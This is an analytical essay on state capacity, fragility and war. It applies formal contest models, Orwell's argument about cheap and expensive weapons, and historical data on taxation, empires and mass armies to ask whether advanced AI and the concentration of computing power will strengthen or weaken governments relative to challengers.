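# Advanced AI, State Capacity and Patterns of Conflict

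## State capacity, fragility and the claims about advanced AI

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions: to tax, to administer and to enforce. Political scientists use the idea to explain why some countries grow rich, hold clean elections or avoid civil war while others do not. Writers now also apply it to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some expect AI to let governments watch, tax and police their populations far more thoroughly than any can today. Others expect it to help citizens, companies and rebels sooner than it helps officials, and some think wars will become more frequent, smaller or perhaps rarer as a result. Most of these claims are forecasts, and they are less well established than the older concepts they rely on.

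### State capacity and its three parts

The usual starting point is a lecture by the German sociologist Max Weber. *Politics as a Vocation* (Weber, 1919) defines the state by its means, as the body that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its territory. Under this definition, private force can exist only as far as the state permits it. A militia that collects tolls on a highway and answers to nobody therefore threatens the monopoly, while a licensed security guard does not.

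Force alone is a poor measure of a modern government, which also has to keep land registers and pay teachers. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman (2021) focus on the jobs people most commonly expect of a state: protecting against outside threats, keeping internal order, providing the basic administration and infrastructure that an economy needs, and raising revenue. They identify three kinds of capacity behind these jobs. Extractive capacity is the ability to raise revenue. Other writers, including a commentator for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, call this fiscal capacity. Coercive capacity is the force a state needs to hold its borders, contain armed rivals and make people obey the law. Administrative capacity covers competent officials, good records and the means to deliver services in every district.

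The three depend on one another. To collect an income tax, officials must find the taxpayer, know roughly what she earns, trust the collector not to pocket the money, and be able to penalise her if she refuses to pay. Taxation therefore requires some administration and coercion, and many researchers use tax revenue as a proxy for overall state capacity. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) puts tax revenue at close to 50% of national income in western and northern Europe and at less than 10% in many countries of sub-Saharan Africa.

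State capacity differs from despotic power and from scope, though people often confuse it with both. Despotic power is the sociologist Michael Mann's term for the range of actions rulers can take without negotiating with anyone. A dictator may be free to order whatever he likes, yet have few of his orders carried out outside the capital. Scope is the range of tasks a government takes on. Hanson and Sigman use the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's example of the United States, where government takes on relatively few tasks but enforces its laws strongly within them. A government that hands a service to private firms narrows its scope but does not necessarily lose capacity.

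State capacity is hard to measure, so Hanson and Sigman treat it as a hidden quantity and estimate it statistically. According to Our World in Data's *State Capacity Index* (2023), their estimates combine 21 indicators and cover 1960 to 2015. They end seven years before the release of ChatGPT, so researchers cannot use them to test claims about today's AI.

### Fragile states

A fragile state is one that cannot reliably provide security, law and basic services across its territory. *States of Fragility 2025*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines fragility more broadly, as exposure to risk combined with too little resilience to manage, absorb or mitigate it. The weakness may lie in a state, a system or a community, and every country is somewhat fragile by this definition. The OECD's chapter *The state of fragility in 2025* rates fragility as high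 or extreme in 61 of the 177 countries and territories it covers. They are home to a quarter of the world's people and 72% of its extreme poor.

Acemoglu and Robinson cite an influential argument by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin that societies fall into civil war mainly because they lack state capacity. The OECD's figures partly fit this argument. In 2023 there were 59 state-based armed conflicts, meaning conflicts with a government on at least one side and at least 25 battle deaths in the year. In 47 of them, at least one participant came from a place with high or extreme fragility. But only 27 of the 61 fragile places had organised violence that year, so most were weak without being at war. Conversely, the OECD still rated Ukraine's overall fragility medium to low after three years of conventional war on its territory, because its political and social institutions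 had kept working, with funding from its allies.

The World Bank now classifies weak institutions and armed conflict separately. Until 2026 it published a single list that mixed the two. *Fragility, Conflict, and Violence* (2026) replaces it with two lists. One covers 24 countries where at least a fifth of the population lives in districts or provinces with elevated conflict deaths. The other covers poorer countries that score below 3.0 on the Bank's assessment of policies and institutions. A country can appear on one list, both or neither. Anyone who argues that AI will weaken governments and that more wars will follow therefore has to defend both claims.

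### Absolute and relative capacity

A government's absolute capacity is what it can do with its own staff, money and powers. Its relative capacity compares those means with the means other people have to resist, evade or replace it. Absolute capacity can grow while relative capacity falls. Suppose a tax office uses AI to double the number of audits it completes, while the companies it audits use AI to produce ten times as many complicated ownership structures. The office can do more than before, but its relative capacity has probably fallen.

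In the simplest model of a contest, which economists associate with Gordon Tullock, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' total capacity. If a government has 10 units of capacity and its challengers have 5, the government wins two times in three. If both then grow to 15, the government's capacity has risen by half, but its chance of winning has fallen to one in two. These numbers are invented, but most claims that AI will weaken the state have this form, in that they predict challengers will gain proportionally more capacity than the government. Few people expect the government itself to become less capable.

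Acemoglu and Robinson build a fuller theory on a contest of the same general kind. Elites who control the state build its capacity, while society builds its ability to organise and act together. Both help provide public goods, and each side also uses its own strength to compete for control of policy. Building capacity becomes easier past a certain threshold. Britain's excise tax, for example, needed officers whom the government had trained, paid, supervised and stationed throughout the country, but once they were in place, extending the system cost much less. Small initial differences can therefore lead similar countries to very different outcomes. Prussia's rulers overpowered society and built a despotic state. Montenegro's clans were too strong for any real state to form before the twentieth century. In Switzerland the two sides were more evenly matched and each kept building in response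 to the other, producing what Acemoglu and Robinson call an inclusive state.

Two of their results bear directly on AI. State capacity ends up highest in the inclusive case, because rulers whom nobody can challenge have less reason to keep building it. And the same increase in state power may move a weak state towards the inclusive path or turn an inclusive state despotic. If that is right, AI's effect on a state depends on where the country starts.

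The theory applies imperfectly to arguments about AI. "Society" in the model consists of citizens who can organise, and their pressure is part of what makes the state improve. Arguments about AI usually count companies and criminal groups among the state's rivals too, and criminal groups that gain better software do not press the state to improve its courts.

### The narrow corridor and its two exits

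Acemoglu and Robinson gave this balance a more popular name in their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, which argues that liberty survives only in a narrow space between despotism and lawlessness. In MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, Acemoglu said that a society that is too weak gets despotism, while one that is too strong gets a state unable to protect its citizens. Their labels for states borrow Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's image of the sovereign state. Speaking to the British magazine Prospect, Robinson gave China as an example of a "despotic Leviathan" and Yemen and Lebanon as places close to an "absent Leviathan". The "shackled Leviathan" is between the two, strong but under control. Staying there takes constant effort because state and society each keep trying to gain an advantage over the other.

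In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (March 2025), Bullock, Hammond and Krier apply this scheme to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that does at least as well as 90% of skilled adults on many kinds of mental work. They think AGI could push a free society out of the corridor on either side.

AI can move a state towards the despotic Leviathan because the improvements that make agencies faster, cheaper and more consistent also serve surveillance and control. As software takes over decisions that thousands of officials used to make, authority may become concentrated among very few people. A state can move towards the absent Leviathan if AGI spreads faster among individuals and civil society groups than among governments. The state then loses legitimacy and capacity "relative to non-state actors", and malicious groups can use the same systems to disrupt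 elections or coordinate insurgencies. Hammond has elsewhere sketched a scenario in which government withdraws from much of what it now does.

Digital payments are a small precedent for both movements. Bullock and colleagues note that the shift from cash to electronic payment made economic activity much easier for governments to see and helped suppress black markets in countries such as India. But cryptocurrencies opened new routes for laundering money.

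Much therefore depends on who adopts the technology first, and adoption takes more than owning a tool. Bullock and colleagues describe a field evaluation of a model that a tax department used to detect fraudulent firms. Inspections confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist, but the department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings. This is a single case involving an older kind of AI. The paper's overall argument rests on concepts and historical analogy, with no formal model or estimate of which exit is more likely. The exits are also not mutually exclusive, since a government could gain near-total surveillance of its capital and lose control of a border province in the same decade.

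AI has advanced a long way since the paper appeared. The paper's example of a promising AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself, solved 49% of the problems in a software-engineering test. At the end of 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The evaluator METR (November 2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models can complete, half of the time, tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. More than a billion people use AI. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models, and the leading developers have stronger ones that they have not released. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are some months behind, and the best of them are Chinese.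 A small ministry or a rebel movement with enough hardware can thus run something close to what the leading companies were selling earlier, without anyone's permission. But a few firms hold the best systems, and Carneiro Júnior (2026) argues in *The Faceless War* that AI is concentrating critical infrastructure in private hands. Large companies may be the non-state actors that gain the most power relative to governments.

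### The nature and the character of war

Military writers separate what war is from how people fight it. In *Understanding War's Enduring Nature Alongside its Changing Character*, Mewett (2014) follows the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz in describing war's nature as violent, interactive and political, so that anything lacking one of these elements is not war. War's character, meaning how wars are fought, by whom and at what scale, varies with technology, law, culture and forms of organisation. Hoffman, a former Marine officer, applies the distinction to autonomous weapons and concludes that war will remain politically directed violence even with more intelligent machines in it.

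Some scholars doubt that Clausewitz held the nature of war to be fixed. Echevarria (2017), in *War's Changing Character and Varying Nature*, points to a declaration of 1812 that Clausewitz drafted for himself and several fellow officers. It describes the wars before the French Revolution as cautious and similar to duels, and the wars after it as struggles of whole nations. Clausewitz thought that war's nature had changed, and he later called that nature composite and variable. The dispute has some relevance to AI because the change he saw came from ordinary people joining the fight, and automated armies could reverse it by replacing them. On either reading, though, claims about the number and size of wars concern war's character.

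Technology's influence on that character is easy to overrate. A Hoover Institution essay on AI and war cites the historian Trevor Dupuy, who found that armies in contact with the enemy advance hardly any faster than they did in the early nineteenth century. Napoleon covered about 14 kilometres a day on the way to Moscow in 1812, and Hitler's armoured forces covered about 10 in 1941. Opponents adapt, often more quickly and cheaply than the inventor can develop the next weapon. New ways of fighting do reshape states, but Mewett thinks it "almost certainly more true" that the organisation of a state shapes its wars.

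### Three separate hypotheses

Predictions about AI, government and war tend to arrive as one story. It contains at least three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakening hypothesis holds that governments, companies and other organisations will grow weaker relative to the individuals and small groups they deal with. Tax revenue and control of territory are reasonable measures for governments, but they can test the hypothesis only when combined with measures of what those individuals and groups have gained.

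According to the fragmentation hypothesis, conflicts will become more numerous and smaller. Number and size can change independently. If one rebel army splits into ten militias that fight each other, the number of non-state conflicts (those in which no side is a government) may rise sharply while total deaths stay the same.

The coordination hypothesis concerns transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, agreeing terms and enforcing them. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI agents could gather information, negotiate and enforce agreements for their users, making possible many bargains that now cost too much to arrange. A factory and its neighbours might settle a noise dispute by direct payment, whereas today a regulator can only permit or ban the noise. This is a conjecture, and no measurements support it yet.

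In a hypothetical province, rebels and the government are fighting over the income from a mine. Mediators use AI agents to translate between the parties, work out the cost of a hundred ways to divide the money, and check satellite images each night for breaches of the ceasefire. The parties reach a settlement in two months instead of the two years it would once have taken. In the next province, five village militias that have never managed to act together use the same software to pool their funds, arrange supplies and agree on a date for an uprising. Easier coordination has helped end one war and start another. The government now collects its share of the mine's income but faces a united enemy next door, so it may be stronger or weaker than before.

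## How the cost of winning a war strengthens or weakens states

A government keeps its monopoly of force more easily when force is expensive. George Orwell made this argument in *You and the Atom Bomb*, a newspaper column published ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, in which he complained that hardly anyone was asking how difficult an atomic bomb was to make. He argued that, as a general rule, ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend towards despotism, while the common people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as weapons for despots, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic weapons.

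Orwell credited the success of the American and French revolutions to the flintlock musket, which workshops almost anywhere could make. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could make it and it was easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence and sometimes win. He thought every later military invention favoured the state over the individual and industrial countries over poor ones. He counted five powers able to fight a great war in 1939 and three in 1945. Only three or four countries had the industry to build the atomic bomb, so he expected it to leave a few super-states that could not conquer one another and would stop fighting large wars, while their subjects lost any hope of revolt. He thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have returned the world to barbarism, or might have ended national sovereignty and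 the centralised police state.

Orwell expected exceptions to his rule, and he added that a simple weapon helps the weak only while nobody can counter it. The rule also combines two factors that can move in opposite directions. The first is the least a group must spend to have the weapon at all. The second is the return on further spending, which determines whether a side with twice the money wins slightly more often or nearly always. A single musket was cheap, but a drilled army of musketeers, with fortresses and a fleet to supply it, was among the most expensive things a government could buy.

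### A model of money and victory

*State Capacity and Military Conflict*, by the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015), presents a formal theory based on the return on further spending. It starts from a puzzle about the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that "war made states" because rulers who needed money for armies had to create offices to collect taxes. Medieval Europe and precolonial Bali also fought constantly, yet neither produced the centralised, heavily taxing states that appeared in Europe after 1500.

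In their model, two rulers each decide how much of their own country's tax collection to take over. Local nobles keep the taxes from any district a ruler leaves alone, and to take over a district he has to buy them off or crush them. He begins with the least hostile districts, so each further unit of revenue costs more than the last. Raising revenue R costs him c × R², where c measures how divided the country is. In permanent peace he receives the revenue for two periods and does best by setting R at 1/c, so a country twice as divided raises half as much.

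War breaks out with probability θ. Each ruler then spends his first period's revenue on fighting, and the winner takes both countries' revenue in the second period. If the armies are of equal size, the home ruler H defeats the foreign ruler F with probability

p = R_H^λ / (R_H^λ + R_F^λ)

The exponent λ is the money sensitivity of war. When λ is 0, revenue makes no difference and each side has an even chance of winning. When λ is 1, each side's chance equals its share of total revenue, as in Tullock's simple contest. When λ is 3, a ruler with twice his enemy's revenue has an eight in nine chance of winning.

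A threat of war changes what an extra unit of revenue is worth to a ruler in three ways. The extra revenue improves his chance of winning and seizing the enemy's revenue. It also gives the enemy more to seize if the ruler is beaten. And fighting consumes revenue that he could otherwise have enjoyed.

The sizes of these effects are easy to work out when the two countries are identical. An extra unit raises the chance of victory by λ/(4R), and victory brings a total revenue of 2R, so the gain is λ/2. Each ruler loses half the time, which takes away 1/2. War swallows the whole of the unit raised in the first period, which takes away 1. The total is (λ − 3)/2, and each ruler's best choice of revenue comes out as

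R* = (1/c) × [1 + (θ/4)(λ − 3)]

In this formula, the threat of war strengthens states only if λ exceeds 3. If the probability of war, θ, is 0.5, both rulers raise a quarter less revenue than they would in permanent peace when λ is 1, the same amount when λ is 3, and a quarter more when λ is 5. Tilly's claim thus holds only where extra revenue raises the chance of victory enough. Where it does not, rulers have less reason to build a good tax system, because it would mostly benefit whoever conquers them.

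The part of this result that supports Tilly is less firmly proved. Gennaioli and Voth prove that an equilibrium, in which each ruler's choice is the best reply to the other's, exists when λ is at most 1, but they don't prove this for higher values. Above 1, returns to money can rise so steeply that a ruler's problem may have no stable solution, or several. The claim about values of λ above 3 therefore holds only if a symmetric equilibrium exists.

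To study wars whose outcomes depend heavily on money, a second version of the model replaces the curve with a straight line. If two countries are equally good at fighting, country H's chance of winning is p = 1/2 + λ(R_H − R_F). War builds states here when λ exceeds 3c/4. This threshold is closer to the original one than it looks, because the original curve has a slope of λ/4 when both revenues equal 1. With c = 1, a slope of 3/4 therefore corresponds to the earlier value of λ = 3. The straight line works only if λ is not too high relative to c and θ, and if both sides keep some chance of winning.

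The linear version also covers unequal countries. At low λ, the threat of war leads both the cohesive country and the divided one to raise less revenue than they would in peacetime. As λ rises, the cohesive country begins to raise more than in peacetime, while the divided one still raises less. At the highest values, both raise more. But if the divided country is also sufficiently worse at fighting, a rise in λ makes it cut its revenue further, because competing is no longer worthwhile. The same change in military technology can therefore strengthen some states and weaken their neighbours.

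### Who gains by attacking

Gennaioli and Voth then let rulers choose whether to fight, and assume that war also destroys part of the revenue the winner would collect. A ruler attacks if his chance of winning, multiplied by the combined revenue left after the war, is greater than his current revenue.

Take a richer country with revenue 2 and a poorer one with revenue 1, and let war destroy a tenth. The winner collects 2.7.

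| Money sensitivity (λ) | Richer side's chance of winning | Richer side expects from war (has 2) | Poorer side expects from war (has 1) | Who gains by attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 1.58 | 1.12 | The poorer side |
| 1 | 67% | 1.80 | 0.90 | Neither |
| 3 | 89% | 2.40 | 0.30 | The richer side |

When money hardly matters, the poorer ruler has a reason to attack even though he will probably lose, because he risks little and could win a great deal. The richer ruler is confident enough to attack when money matters very much. With these revenues, neither side gains from war while λ is between about 0.77 and 1.51. When λ equals 1, neither side has a reason to fight, whatever their revenues, because each expects to win exactly the share it already owns, minus the damage.

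When war destroys more revenue, peace holds over a wider range of λ. If war destroyed a third of revenue instead of a tenth, the winner would collect only 2, and neither country could gain by attacking at any λ above zero. Orwell's prediction that super-states with atomic bombs would avoid fighting each other depends on the same reasoning.

The example holds revenues fixed, whereas in the full model rulers choose them with war in mind. Under the linear contest function, the full model still makes war most likely when money matters a great deal to the outcome or hardly at all. When money hardly matters, rulers go to war only if fighting is not too destructive. Rulers who raise equal revenue never fight, because war would destroy money and give each only an even chance of winning. The model also assumes that rulers cannot trust each other to honour a payment for peace, so they cannot avoid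 the damage by making such a deal.

This matters for the fragmentation hypothesis of more numerous, smaller conflicts. In the model, a fall in λ from a high value can first make war rarer and then make it more common. Over the same fall, war shifts steadily from moving revenue to larger states to moving it to smaller ones, which breaks up concentrations of power. A count of wars alone would not show whether war was concentrating power or breaking it up.

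### Gunpowder and the growth of taxation

Gennaioli and Voth identify a period in which λ probably rose. After 1400, cannon could destroy in hours medieval walls that had once withstood a year's siege. Italian engineers responded with low earthen bulwarks faced in brick, which resisted cannon fire but were very expensive. Firearms also required training, so rulers began to keep soldiers in garrisons all year. Professional navies followed. In the eighteenth century, even one of the English navy's smaller ships cost more than the capital of the largest industrial companies. Military spending regularly made up 80% or more of government expenditure.

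Taxation grew with the cost of war. By Gennaioli and Voth's measure, annual tax revenue per head in England rose from 1.5 days of a town worker's wages in 1500 to 15.5 days by the late eighteenth century. The combined revenue of the major European powers grew about twentyfold, from 214 to 4,400 tons of silver a year. Much of this increase came from better administration. After Prussia took Silesia from Austria in 1740, it replaced private tax collectors with salaried officials, suppressed the regional assembly and more than doubled what the province paid.

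Other states grew weaker. Ottoman tax pressure fell from 1.7 to 1.5. In Poland, reform needed the unanimous consent of an assembly of nobles. Its revenue was half of England's in 1500 but a twentieth in 1780, and its neighbours then divided the country among themselves.

Gennaioli and Voth collected data on 374 European battles fought between 1500 and the end of the eighteenth century to test whether money had become more useful in war. Before 1650, the richer power won slightly less than half the time, and a larger revenue advantage did not help. After 1650, it won more often, and a larger advantage raised its chance of victory to up to three times that of the poorer side. Population made no consistent difference in either period.

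The contrast looks less secure once the regression controls for population, allies and naval battles. That regression includes 215 battles after 1650 but only 38 before. The estimated effect of revenue is 0.45 in the earlier period, too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and 0.62 in the later one, significant only at a lenient threshold. The two estimates differ by less than half the standard error of the first. Money seems to have helped after 1650, but these battles do not firmly establish that it helped more than it had before.

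The sample also omits sieges, civil conflicts and peasant revolts. Leaving out sieges probably understates the value of money, because fortresses cost so much. The soldier and statesman Roger Boyle wrote in the 1670s that "you will have 20 sieges for one battell". Leaving out revolts prevents a direct test of Orwell's rule, because he cared most about whether ordinary people could fight their own government.

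The evidence on state-building fits the model better, though it rests on only 53 observations, each of one country over a half-century. After 1650, tax pressure fell in a third of the cases involving divided countries and in an eighth of those involving cohesive ones. War among a country's neighbours provides a further test, because it gives the country's ruler reason to expect war at home. When there was a lot of war nearby, both cohesive and divided countries raised taxes unusually slowly before 1650, but only divided ones did afterwards. The model predicts this pattern if money sensitivity was low at first and then rose.

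Gennaioli and Voth say that they are looking for correlations consistent with their theory and do not identify causes. For example, incomes had risen after the Black Death, and princes may have spent more on war simply because they were richer. They reply that taxes grew much faster than incomes, and that prosperity does not explain why England and Poland diverged so much.

Gennaioli and Voth's account also conflicts with Orwell's view of how costly weapons affect liberty, because expensive war favours states that can raise money, and some of those were parliamentary. In an extension of their model, a ruler can guarantee local power holders a share of the taxes. This weakens their opposition and makes centralising easier, so a ruler under military pressure may accept limits on his power to collect more tax. Gennaioli and Voth cite the economic historian Mark Dincecco, who found that European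 governments with constitutional constraints taxed more than absolutist or fragmented ones between 1650 and 1913. Acemoglu and Robinson likewise expect state capacity to be highest where society can check its rulers.

The timing is also a problem for Orwell. The flintlock musket, his example of a democratic weapon, spread through European armies after 1650, when richer powers were beating poorer ones. The musket could still have been democratic in his sense, because how much money affects the outcome depends on the kind of fight as well as on the weapon. A farmer could own a musket and join an uprising, but a king needed money to keep tens of thousands of musketeers drilled, fed and protected by fortresses.

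### Computing power and the rising value of money

Whether AI raises or lowers λ depends first on how much of its military value comes from large-scale computing. Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train the strongest models, and running many copies of a model also takes many chips. A few companies own most of these chips, and their share is growing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its data do not cover every owner, and it compares chips by peak speed, which only approximates their usefulness.

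According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used the equivalent of about 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. The company has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, around three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that capital spending on AI across the industry was approaching $1 trillion a year.

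Single sites have grown just as fast. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. It expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents the following month. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one of China's largest sites, a complex in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the total expected for Colossus 2. Even this smaller site cost an estimated $6.4 billion, more than any rebel movement could pay.

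The Chinese case also shows that revenue is not always enough. A seventeenth-century king with enough silver could usually buy cannon, but a wealthy government today may be unable to buy the best chips at any price. Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory, a component that advanced AI chips need, and its chips get less computing out of each unit of memory than Nvidia's do. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

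Governments also own little of this equipment. They can rent it, as OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, but only while its owners and the states that regulate those owners are willing to supply it. The countries that host the data centres can tax them and perhaps commandeer them in wartime. Computing power therefore probably raises the military value of money more for states that already have access to the chips than for states that only have the cash.

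These figures all measure inputs, not whether a state with ten times the computing power wins more battles. Gennaioli and Voth tried to show that link for tax revenue, but for computing power it is still a conjecture.

### Open models and the falling price of entry

Open-weight models have the opposite effect, because anyone can download a model that someone else paid to develop. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. The difference was 8 points on its index of general capability, similar to the step from OpenAI's GPT-5 to its GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than before, up from about three months in October 2025.

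For skills with a more obvious military use, the lag seems longer, although it may be shrinking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyberattack tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. A newer model was the leading open model in October, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put its lag at 6 to 7 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, judged that the summer's leading open model was still significantly less capable at cyber operations than the strongest closed American models. The estimates use different tests, so they do not form a trend, but all are well under a year.

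Open models are also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. In another comparison, the closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Small models also help reduce costs. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of the best systems within a year. Prices may not keep falling, though, because demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

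The contest function does not imply that cheaper AI lowers λ, because it depends only on the ratio of the two sides' revenues. If the price of running a model falls by 90%, poor and rich states can both run ten times as many copies, and their chances of winning stay the same. Lower prices help the weaker side when they let it reach a threshold it previously could not, or when extra copies soon stop being useful.

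Open weights have a similar limit, because they narrow the gap in the quality of the two sides' models but not in how many copies each side can run. If two armies use the same downloaded model to direct drones and search satellite images, the one with fourteen times as many chips can watch more of the front and test more plans. AI may therefore lower the minimum cost of fighting, which was Orwell's main concern, while increasing the advantage gained from further spending.

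### Wars between states and attacks by small groups

These two effects matter to different degrees in different conflicts. In a long war between states, each side tries to destroy or outlast the other's forces. More chips, drones and factories keep adding to its strength, and a side that falls behind has to make up the difference. High money sensitivity is most plausible in this kind of war. Even a lag of several months could be decisive if a new capability let one side disable the other's air defences in the first week, but in a war lasting years, production would probably matter more.

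A small group attacking a state usually has a narrow aim, such as destroying a pipeline, extorting money from a city or surviving until the army leaves. Once it has a tool good enough for that, a better one may add little. The state must spread its extra spending over thousands of possible targets, and the group chooses which to attack. In these conflicts, spending more may therefore do little to improve either side's chances.

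Suppose a state has 100 times the revenue of a group. The group wins about once in a million attempts when λ is 3, once in 101 when λ is 1, and once in 11 when λ is 0.5. In the model, the winner takes everything the state has, so attacking when λ is 0.5 would be worth, on average, more than eight times the group's present income, even after the war destroyed a tenth of the prize. Real groups seldom capture a treasury. But many have no territory or tax base that an enemy can seize, so they may accept poor odds for a much smaller reward.

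Money can still buy a defence, which Orwell called an "answer". A government or large company could use AI to inspect all its systems at once and repair the weak ones before an attacker found them, which would raise λ for small attacks too. How often that happens depends on how quickly organisations adopt AI, and large ones tend to be slow.

The security writer Bruce Schneier described this delay in *The Quick vs. the Strong* (2017). He argued that criminals, dissidents and other outsiders usually benefit first from a new technology because they are more agile, while powerful institutions adopt it later but have more power for it to magnify. The early internet helped protesters organise and get around censors. Governments and large companies then learned to use it for surveillance and control, and by 2017 he thought the trend favoured the powerful. He expected the advantage to keep shifting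 between the two groups.

In the model, λ would fall when a technology first spreads and rise again as large organisations learn to spend money on it. Schneier's essay offers examples but no measurements, and AI may not follow the internet's path, since very large companies are the first to have the best AI models. But the lag of open models gives a rough idea of how long a head start lasts, and a six-month lead gives little protection to a defence ministry that takes two years to approve new software.

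## Weapons, mass armies and the size of states

Gennaioli and Voth's evidence that expensive warfare strengthened some states, including a study of 374 battles, comes from one continent and about three centuries. If military technology sets the scale of government in general, its effects should also appear in ancient empires, in the railway age and since 1945. They are fairly easy to find up to about 1900, but in the twentieth century armies grew to the largest in history while Europe divided into smaller states.

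### Iron, cavalry and the first large empires

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) compares 17 possible causes of the growth of large, complex societies. It uses data from Seshat, a database of world history that describes 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. The possible causes include irrigation, markets, money, class divisions, belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, and the productivity of farming. The two that concern weapons are the variety and sophistication of a society's military technology and the spread of iron working and cavalry.

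The researchers measured complexity by a society's scale (its population, territory and largest settlement), the number of levels in its hierarchies, and how specialised its government was. For each measure, they tried every combination of the candidate variables, more than 100,000 in all, and chose the one that fitted best after a penalty for each added variable. All three chosen combinations include the productivity of farming, the time since farming began and both weapons measures. Iron and cavalry have by far the strongest statistical support. The general measure of weapons has weaker support and is not statistically significant for scale. None of the three combinations includes irrigation, markets, money or public works.

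A correlation between weapons and size would prove little by itself, because large states can also afford better weapons. Turchin and colleagues therefore test whether weapons in one century help to predict a society's size in the next, after allowing for the size it has already reached. Their equation for scale is

Scale in the next century = −0.24 + 1.2 × S − 0.04 × S² + 0.10 × A + 0.00002 × Y + 0.16 × I

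where S is present scale, A is farm output in tons per hectare, Y is the number of years since farming began, and I is an index of iron and cavalry. The index goes from 0 to 2 when both reach a region, which adds 0.32 to scale a century later. One unit of scale stands for a tenfold increase, so 0.32 means that the society roughly doubles in size. The negative squared term slows growth as a society gets larger, until it settles at a new and higher level.

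Eurasian history largely fits this pattern. Empires of about three million square kilometres arose in each major region three or four centuries after cavalry appeared there. The largest empires then stayed near that size for almost two thousand years, until gunpowder spread.

Cavalry also provides the best evidence on whether military technology made states larger or large states produced the technology. Stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas invented mounted warfare, so large states did not create it. Empires such as China later went to great lengths to obtain horses. Turchin and colleagues also cite a separate analysis in which a society's size and institutions did not help to predict its later weapons. But prediction across time cannot rule out every hidden cause. The analysis also found that societies near the main routes across Africa and Eurasia acquired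 better weapons, and trade along those routes could have made states larger as well.

One objection to using a list of weapons as evidence is that archaeologists often judge how violent a period was from injuries such as fractured skulls. Turchin and colleagues reply that they want to know how much societies invested in defending themselves, which people do when neighbours threaten them. They also report a correlation above 0.9 between their weapons measure and a separate measure of the severity of war. The objection matters less for this section, which is about how weapons affected states, because the measure records weapons directly.

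Other archaeologists dispute the role given to farming, since some societies of hunters and fishers grew large and hierarchical without it. Turchin and colleagues accept that farming may not be necessary for growth, but argue that foraging societies stopped growing at a much smaller size. They concede that Seshat lacks some relevant cases, including fishing societies on the northwest coast of North America. They respond to the concern that iron and cavalry were Eurasian developments by pointing out that the general weapons measure covers every region. They also cite Hawaii, where at least four chiefdoms shared the islands until one ruler, Kamehameha I, obtained Western arms and united them.

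The review *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* counts eight quantitative works on social complexity, six of which use the Seshat database. A systematic error in Seshat's coding would therefore affect most of these works.

These findings fit badly with Orwell's rule that cheap weapons help ordinary people against their rulers. Stateless societies could make individual weapons and armour as easily as empires could, yet the spread of such weapons led to bigger governments. Turchin and colleagues favour competition as the explanation. Once every neighbour has cavalry, the societies that survive are those large and well organised enough to field more of it.

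### Railways and the mass army

Before the nineteenth century, an army of a million men would have starved. Transporting enough food for a large army was too difficult, so soldiers took what they needed from the land they crossed and had to move on once they had stripped it. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) argues that railways removed this limit and that the telegraph let generals command the much larger armies that resulted. Its data cover thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000.

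| Century | Average size of a great power's forces in war years | Average share of population in the forces in war years | Share of years a great power spent at war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% | 65% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% | 60% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% | 25% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% | 23% |

The share of people under arms hardly changed for three centuries, so most of the growth in armies before 1900 reflected population growth. The share doubled in the twentieth century, mainly because of the two world wars.

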